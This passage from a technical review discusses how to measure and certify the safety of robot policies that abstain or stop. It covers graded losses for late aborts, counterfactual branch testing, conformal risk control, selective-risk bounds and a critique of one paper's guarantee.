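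An evaluator can reduce this problem by publishing the components of the loss and the range of weights over which a conclusion holds. In the example, P2 has the lower average loss whenever 2v + 3w is less than 2. A reader who thinks a late abort without an incident is harmless will prefer P2 as long as v is below 1, while one who sets v at 1 will prefer P1 if such aborts do any harm. If one policy causes less harm of every kind, the choice between them doesn't depend on the weights.

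*AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether language-model agents hold back when they should, reports its results in a similar way. Its main score counts silent inaction as a failure because the user then has nothing to respond to. This happened in 17.8% of the runs that called for abstention. The researchers recalculated the scores of 17 models, giving silent inaction half credit and then full credit. With half credit, the ranking barely changed, and its correlation with the original was 0.96. With full credit, the correlation fell to 0.81, and one model, Kimi K2.5, gained 24 percentage points. A robot evaluation could also report its results with no credit, half credit and full credit for late aborts. This would take almost no extra work because the recordings stay the same.

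### Comparing an abort with carrying on

The graded loss should also avoid counting the same harm twice. If an evaluator counts the full harm of the hazard as soon as the robot passes the commit point and then adds any harm from the fallback, stopping can only make the score worse. The loss before the stop should include only harm that has already occurred. Harm that is unavoidable but has not yet occurred belongs in the second term, and it would also occur if the robot continued.

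To judge the decision to stop, compare the abort with the same episode left to run:

effect of the stop = harm with the stop − harm without it.

Both outcomes include the harm done before the stop, so that harm cancels out. A negative result means that stopping helped, even if the stop came late. Suppose a robot has already poured enough water on a laptop to cause a loss of 0.3, and emptying the cup would raise the loss to 1. If the robot stops and spills a little more, for a final loss of 0.4, the effect of the stop is 0.4 − 1 = −0.6. The second convention would score both outcomes as 1.

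The takeover results provide such a comparison, because the original policy continued from the same states in which the other policies tried to stop. After the later takeover, the rates for three of the tasks were:

| Task and result | Left to run | Return to home pose | Hold with SAFI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle on the rack: completed | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Bottle on the rack: incident | 0% | 65% | 0% |
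| Cream cheese: completed | 97.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Cream cheese: incident | 25% | 7.5% | 0% |
| Bowl between plate and ramekin: completed | 100% | 0% | 27.5% |
| Bowl between plate and ramekin: incident | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If a prohibited placement of the bottle has a loss of 1, returning to the home pose is better than carrying on only if the average loss from an incident is below about 1.5. In the cream cheese task, the same fallback reduced both completions and incidents, so it was better whatever their weights. For the bowl, returning home was better than holding still. It may therefore be right to respond to a bad late abort by changing the fallback. A score that penalized only the timing would reward stopping less often.

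The bottle and cream cheese episodes ended when the robot completed the task, so the comparison leaves out anything that fell afterwards. A fair test would observe both versions for the same length of time.

Comparisons of whole systems should use the average graded loss, which includes the harm done before a stop. If they used the effect of the stop instead, a policy could start every hazardous task, do some harm, and then receive credit for preventing the rest. In the laptop example, the stop prevented a loss of 0.6, but a robot that had declined the task before moving would have prevented the entire loss.

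Besides stopping immediately or finishing the task, a robot can continue briefly and then stop. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) presents a system for a walking robot that estimates whether a stop will succeed and switches to a controlled fall if it probably won't. The paper notes that in some brief states an immediate stop may look impossible to recover from, although continuing to walk would return the robot to a state from which it could stop. In such a state, the best choice is to take another step and then stop, which a comparison between stopping now and finishing the task would omit.

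## How far can a measured selective risk be trusted?

Judging a stop requires comparing what happens with it and what would happen without it, but a single episode shows only one of these outcomes. If a monitor stops a robot while it is carrying a bottle to a rack, nobody finds out whether the bottle would have arrived safely. When a classifier rejects a photograph of a part, an inspector can still find out whether the part was cracked.

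Developers of self-driving cars faced the same problem earlier. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) analyzed 6.1 million miles of automated driving in which a trained operator could take over. A takeover might prevent a collision or interrupt a harmless drive. To find out which, the researchers gave a simulator the car's position, speed and sensor readings from just before the takeover and let the driving software continue for a few seconds. If the simulated car crossed the recorded path of another road user, they also simulated that person's reaction.

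More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no contact in simulation. Even so, 29 of the 47 contacts in the paper were simulated, so counting only actual contacts would have missed more than half. The researchers call the simulations "informative, but not definitive", partly because they are still refining their models of human reactions.

### Three ways to run the test

An experimenter can score alarms on recordings of completed episodes, stop the robot live, or save a state and run both continuations from it.

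| Test | Coverage and selective risk | False alarms | Harm from the fallback | Effect of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed recordings | At every threshold | Yes | No | No |
| Live stops | Only at the threshold used | No | Yes | No |
| Both branches from a saved state | At every threshold, if the original episodes run to the end | Yes | Yes, for the fallbacks tested | Yes, within the simulator |

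Completed recordings don't include the fallback. If the task is prohibited, the robot has to carry out the harmful act to produce them, which limits the method to simulation or harmless props.

With live stops, the experimenter sees all the harm that the system causes, including harm from the fallback, but can't tell a necessary stop from a false alarm. Suppose the robot stops in 20 of 100 episodes and fails in 4 of the other 80. Its selective risk is 5%. Without the monitor, it would have failed in between 4 and 24 episodes, so the monitor may have prevented anywhere from 0 to 20 failures. The experimenter could measure the average effect of stopping by ignoring a random half of the alarms, but the robot would carry on after a warning, which may be unacceptable near people.

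### Running both branches

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) used the third method on a large scale. It ran two VLA policies through 1,562 simulated episodes, saved the state of the simulator and the policy between action chunks, and ran 128,340 continuations from 10,083 of these saved states. The policy carried on without interruption in some continuations and resumed after a scripted recovery in others. In the recovery, the arm freezes, sometimes lowers and releases what it is holding, and then backs away.

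This comparison is valid only if restoring a state works properly, so the researchers switched off the random disturbances and checked that a restored episode continued exactly as the original had. They then switched the disturbances back on and ran each continuation at least four times. They called a state recoverable if a cautious estimate of its chance of success was at least 50%, so two successes in four runs would not be enough.

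On tasks with altered scenes, the OpenVLA-OFT policy failed in 66 episodes. In 14 of them, at least one saved state was recoverable if the policy simply continued, so a recorded failure doesn't prove that the episode was already lost when the alarm sounded. Adding a scripted recovery raised that number to 34 episodes. In other test conditions, the same script made recovery less likely.

The value of an alarm depends on the fallback that follows it, as in the takeover tests of Liu and colleagues, and on how much time is left. In the *RESCUE* tests, a recovering robot had only what remained of the original 220 steps, so a late recovery could fail simply because time ran out.

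Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also calculated whether it is worth resetting the scene and starting again after an alarm. In their model, catching a failure early saves only the time left in the episode, while a false alarm adds a reset and another attempt. Even a detector that recognized every failure immediately would be worse than never intervening if it raised false alarms in more than 2.0% to 3.3% of successful episodes. On matched test sets, real monitors passed in 61 of 75 verdicts based on conventional measures of accuracy and timing, but in none of the 15 based on this model. The model leaves out physical damage, so more false alarms are worth accepting when a failure means, for example, a broken bottle.

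### Conformal calibration, step by step

All these tests describe past episodes, but users want to know about the next one. The conformal method described earlier for false alarms can also limit other kinds of loss. It sets a threshold so that the average loss on a new case is at most a chosen limit, α. The general procedure has five steps:

1. Decide what counts as a case, such as one episode, and assign it a loss between 0 and 1.
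2. Collect n calibration cases that played no part in training the monitor.
3. For each possible threshold, add up the losses on the calibration cases.
4. Add 1, the worst possible loss on the new case, and divide the total by n + 1.
5. Keep the thresholds for which the result is at most α. If the loss counts errors, choose the one that lets the robot act most often. If it counts false alarms, choose the most sensitive one.

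The condition in the last step is

(total calibration loss + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

With 99 calibration cases and a limit of 5%, the threshold can allow up to four errors. With 19 cases it can allow none, and with fewer than 19 no threshold can meet the condition.

*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) proves that this procedure keeps the expected loss within the limit if the loss can only move in one direction as the threshold increases and new cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that the expected loss is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new cases.

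A particular calibration set can therefore be unrepresentative. In the earlier example, where the alarm threshold was the highest score from 19 successful episodes, the 5% false alarm rate is an average over calibration sets. A household with one robot gets only one calibration, and the true rate is above 5% in about 38% of calibrations and above 10% in about 14%.

### Three bounds that are easy to confuse

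The same procedure can give different guarantees, depending on the loss and the cases used.

| Quantity limited | What counts as a loss | Share of which cases? |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm rate | The monitor stops an episode that would have succeeded | Successful episodes |
| Joint risk | The robot acts and causes an error | All cases |
| Selective risk | The robot acts and causes an error | Covered cases only |

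FIPER, from *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, has the first kind of guarantee, which limits the chance that a successful episode under familiar conditions will set off an alarm at any step. The guarantee doesn't cover missed failures, so a monitor that never raises an alarm would satisfy it. If a policy fails half the time and its monitor stops 5% of successful episodes, the selective risk could be anywhere from 0 to 51%.

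Even the limit on false alarms doesn't strictly cover FIPER's main results. Those results use a separate threshold for each moment, to which the proof doesn't apply, and the detector was trained and calibrated on the same episodes. The real-robot tasks also had only ten calibration episodes each, which can't support a limit below 1 in 11, or 9.1%, unless the monitor never raises an alarm. The reported results, however, average over limits from 1% to 10%.

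Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, distinguish joint risk, which they call marginal deployment risk, from the average risk per deployed case. A limit on joint risk is suitable when there is a fixed tolerance for total harm. With a 5% limit, the expected number of errors over 1,000 cases is at most 50. But they note that a system can meet this limit while acting in only a few, comparatively risky cases. A robot that acts in 10% of cases could fail in half of those and still have a joint risk of 5%.

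Selective risk is harder to limit because a stricter threshold removes cases from both the numerator and the denominator, so the risk can rise or fall. In the earlier example of ten ranked predictions, accepting a seventh prediction raised the selective risk from 0.167 to 0.286, and accepting an eighth lowered it to 0.250. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) warns that the standard method "can fail arbitrarily badly" when a loss behaves this way.

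His solution begins by assigning a loss of 1 to an accepted error, 0 to an accepted correct answer, and α to an abstention. The average of these losses is at most α exactly when the selective risk is at most α. The new loss still moves in both directions, because withholding an error lowers it and withholding a correct answer raises it. Angelopoulos therefore adds an allowance for the instability of the threshold:

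allowance = 2 × max(α, 1 − α) × E[K]/(n + 1).

K is the largest number of places the threshold moves in the ranking when one case is left out, and E[K] is its average. With 375 cases, a limit of 5% and an average K of 2, the allowance is about 1 percentage point. The allowance applies to the average over all cases, so dividing it by coverage gives the excess selective risk, which could be 1.3 points at 78% coverage. Angelopoulos's stated result omits this division, although it follows from his definition of the loss.

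Bai and Jin's procedure limits the average risk per deployed case in a batch. It also accepts graded losses, which would suit late aborts. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) considers the downside of abstaining as well as the risk, and *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) sets separate targets for coverage and for risk among accepted cases.

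### A direct bound on selective risk

An older method gives a guarantee about the threshold actually chosen instead of an average over calibrations. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, start from the number of covered cases, m, and the number of errors among them, k. They then find the risk b at which k or fewer errors would occur with a probability of only δ:

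Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(m, j) × bʲ × (1 − b)ᵐ⁻ʲ = δ.

Here C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of m. For a threshold fixed in advance, the chance that the true selective risk exceeds the calculated b is at most δ. If there are no errors, the formula reduces to

b = 1 − δ^(1/m).

A designer who tries many thresholds and keeps the best one may have been lucky. Geifman and El-Yaniv search for the threshold by repeatedly halving the range, and they divide δ by the number of halvings. With 100 calibration cases there are seven halvings, so a δ of 5% becomes about 0.7% for each check. The designer then needs 97 covered cases without an error to show that the selective risk is below 5%, compared with 59 for a threshold fixed in advance.

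The method works well when data are plentiful. Geifman and El-Yaniv calibrated an image classifier on about 5,000 photographs, with a δ of 0.1%. For a target risk of 1%, the classifier answered 78.6% of a separate test set and got 0.92% of those answers wrong. The test risk stayed below the calculated bound for all six targets. Jürgens and colleagues used the same procedure to decide which molecular identifications to accept. They warn that simply matching the target risk on held-out data ignores the variation between samples.

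Few robot experiments have 5,000 episodes, and the formula assumes independent cases, which rules out counting the steps of one episode separately.

### Checking the guarantee in BOKBO

BOKBO, an abstention layer by Singh and colleagues, shows how a guarantee can go wrong in practice. The preprint describes it as the first formal abstention guarantee for VLA policies that choose among several candidate actions. Its main experiments use ten simulated pick-and-place tasks. At each decision, the system adds random noise to the policy's action chunk to create eight candidates and selects the best. A small network then uses camera images, the arm's position and the selected chunk to predict whether that chunk will cause a safety violation. The layer withholds the chunk if the predicted risk is too high.

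Each task's limit on contact force is 50 newtons or 10 newtons above the 99th percentile of peak forces in expert demonstrations, whichever is higher. The researchers chose this rule because a limit of 50 newtons for every task would have classed 92% of the expert demonstrations with butter as unsafe. The rule also reduced the measured violation rate from 45% to 8.6%. But the limit for butter is 260 newtons, above the 200 newtons that *SafeVLA-Bench* allows. A violation therefore means that the force was unusually high compared with the demonstrations, which may differ from force that causes damage.

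The paper measured a fall in violations from 8.6% to 3.1% at 80% coverage. It also includes a theorem that would bound selective risk: the probability of a violation, given that the layer executes a chunk, is at most the chosen limit of 5%.

The calibration formula doesn't support this. It computes joint risk, which is the number of executed decisions that caused a violation divided by all calibration decisions, including those the layer withheld. At 78% coverage, which the paper reports for one of its tests, a joint risk of 5% permits a selective risk of 0.05/0.78, or about 6.4%. The proof applies the standard conformal argument without accounting for the different denominator of selective risk, the number of executed decisions. The formula also selects the smallest threshold that meets the limit. The researchers presumably meant the largest, because the count of violations rises with the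 threshold and the smallest would withhold every decision.

The difference matters in a calibration set of 375 decisions, where the formula allows 17 violations. If the layer executes 78% of the decisions, or about 292, those 17 are 5.8% of the executed decisions. Geifman and El-Yaniv's bound, with 95% confidence and a threshold fixed in advance, would allow only 8 violations.

The problem is clearer with a score that carries no information about safety. Whatever the threshold, 8.6% of the executed chunks would cause a violation, but the calibration formula would be satisfied once coverage fell to about 58%, because 0.58 × 8.6% is 5%. Singh and colleagues tested such a score, disagreement among the eight candidates, which had almost no correlation with violations. Its selective risk stayed within 5% in only 12% of random splits of the data. The theorem covers poor scores too, so this result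 is hard to reconcile with it.

The learned predictor did much better, staying within 5% in 86% of splits. Some splits can exceed 5% even when the conformal bound is correct, because the bound limits an average. But a user has only one deployment, and in ten simulated single deployments the violation rate ranged from 1.2% to 7.1%.

### An oracle that does too well

The paper also compares BOKBO with an ideal "oracle" that withholds every chunk that would cause a violation. The oracle has a violation rate of zero, coverage of 91%, and a task success rate of 83%, compared with 68% without abstention.

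Abstention alone can't raise success from 68% to 83%. If 68 of 100 attempts succeed and the oracle withholds only 9 of the failures, 68 of the remaining 91 succeed, or about 75%. If success is a share of all attempts, it can't rise above 68%. Reaching 83% would require, for example, a second attempt after an abstention or different cases in the two rows. Singh and colleagues leave the fallback to future work, so the source of the extra successes is unclear.

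The paper's claim that BOKBO achieves 87% of the oracle's safety improvement has a similar problem. BOKBO lowers the violation rate from 8.6% to 3.1%, a reduction of 5.5 percentage points, which is 64% of the oracle's 8.6-point reduction.

### Related decisions on both sides of the split

The larger experiment contains 1,250 decisions from 250 "cells". The researchers split the individual decisions at random into 500 for training the predictor, 375 for calibration and 375 for testing. Each cell has five decisions and the experiment uses five levels of action noise, so each cell is probably one situation tried at each level.

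If decisions were assigned to sets at random, about 87% of test decisions had at least one decision from the same situation in the training set. The predictor could then do well partly by recognizing the situation. Random assignment also makes the calibration and test sets resemble each other, so a threshold can work on the test set without being reliable in a new situation. Assigning all decisions from a situation to the same set would avoid this.

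The evidence on unfamiliar tasks is weaker. When Singh and colleagues trained the predictor on seven tasks and tested it on the other three, the median violation rates were 5.2%, 5.7% and 9.4%. All three exceed the 5% limit, although they count the bound as met on two of the tasks.

The layer also failed when action noise exceeded 0.20, the highest level in the calibration data. At 0.21, the median violation rate among executed chunks was already 5.4%. At 0.25, it was 8.7%, and only 34% of splits met the limit. Coverage at 0.25 was 84%, compared with 78% under the original conditions. The layer intervened less often even though the actions were more dangerous, so monitoring only the intervention rate would have given no warning.

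The fall in violations is still reasonable evidence that the predictor helps in the simulated tasks it was trained on. But it doesn't establish that selective risk stays at or below 5%, even on those tasks.

### How many episodes are enough?

Small samples leave wide margins even when the calculation is correct. In the takeover tests of Liu and colleagues, the rates for individual tasks move in steps of 2.5 percentage points, which suggests 40 runs per task. Their holding policy caused no incidents with the bottle. For 40 independent episodes without an incident, the 95% upper bound is

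1 − 0.05^(1/40) = 7.2%.

The true incident rate could be as high as 1 in 14. A single incident in the 40 runs would raise this upper bound to 11.3%.

Abstentions reduce the sample further. If a monitor stops the robot in 20 of 40 episodes and the other 20 pass without an incident, the upper bound on selective risk is 13.9%. The bound on joint risk is still 7.2%, because all 40 episodes count. Measured coverage is 50%, with a 95% interval from about 34% to 66%.

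| Covered episodes without an incident | 95% upper bound on selective risk |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

These margins matter even when the measured risk is low. In the real-arm test of *Act, Think or Abstain*, the robot failed in 2 of the 50 episodes in which it acted. The measured selective risk is 4%, but the upper bound is 12.1%.

Related cases widen the margin further. In the larger BOKBO experiment, 80% coverage of 375 test decisions leaves 300 executed decisions, and a 3.1% violation rate means about nine violations. If the 300 decisions were independent, the upper bound would be 5.2%. If groups of five always turned out the same way, the sample would be equivalent to only about 60 independent decisions with two violations, and the bound would be about 10%. The correct bound is probably between these two, and resampling whole cells instead of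 single decisions would give a better estimate.

### What to report

A reader can check a selective risk only if the report states what went into it:

- Unit: whether a case is an instruction, an episode, a chunk or a step, and which cases share a scene or an episode.
- Denominator: the number of cases received, covered and excluded, and the number of errors, as counts as well as percentages.
- Cut-off: the moment after which a stop no longer counts as declining the task, and how the evaluator located it.
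- Fallback: what the robot does after a stop, how long the evaluator kept watching, and what harm occurred in that time.
- Threshold source: the data used to set the threshold, their separation from the training and test data, and whether any guarantee concerns false alarms, joint risk or selective risk.
- Intervals: the uncertainty in both coverage and selective risk, calculated from independent groups of cases.

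For a hypothetical test of the bottle task, the main result could read: "In 200 independent episodes, the robot completed 150 without abstaining. Incidents occurred in three of those 150, giving a selective risk of 2.0% (95% upper bound 5.1%) at 75% coverage (95% interval 68% to 81%). We fixed the threshold beforehand on separate episodes. Of the 50 stops, 30 came before motion, 15 before the commit point and 5 after it. The robot held still after each stop, but after two of the stops it dropped the bottle within 30 seconds."
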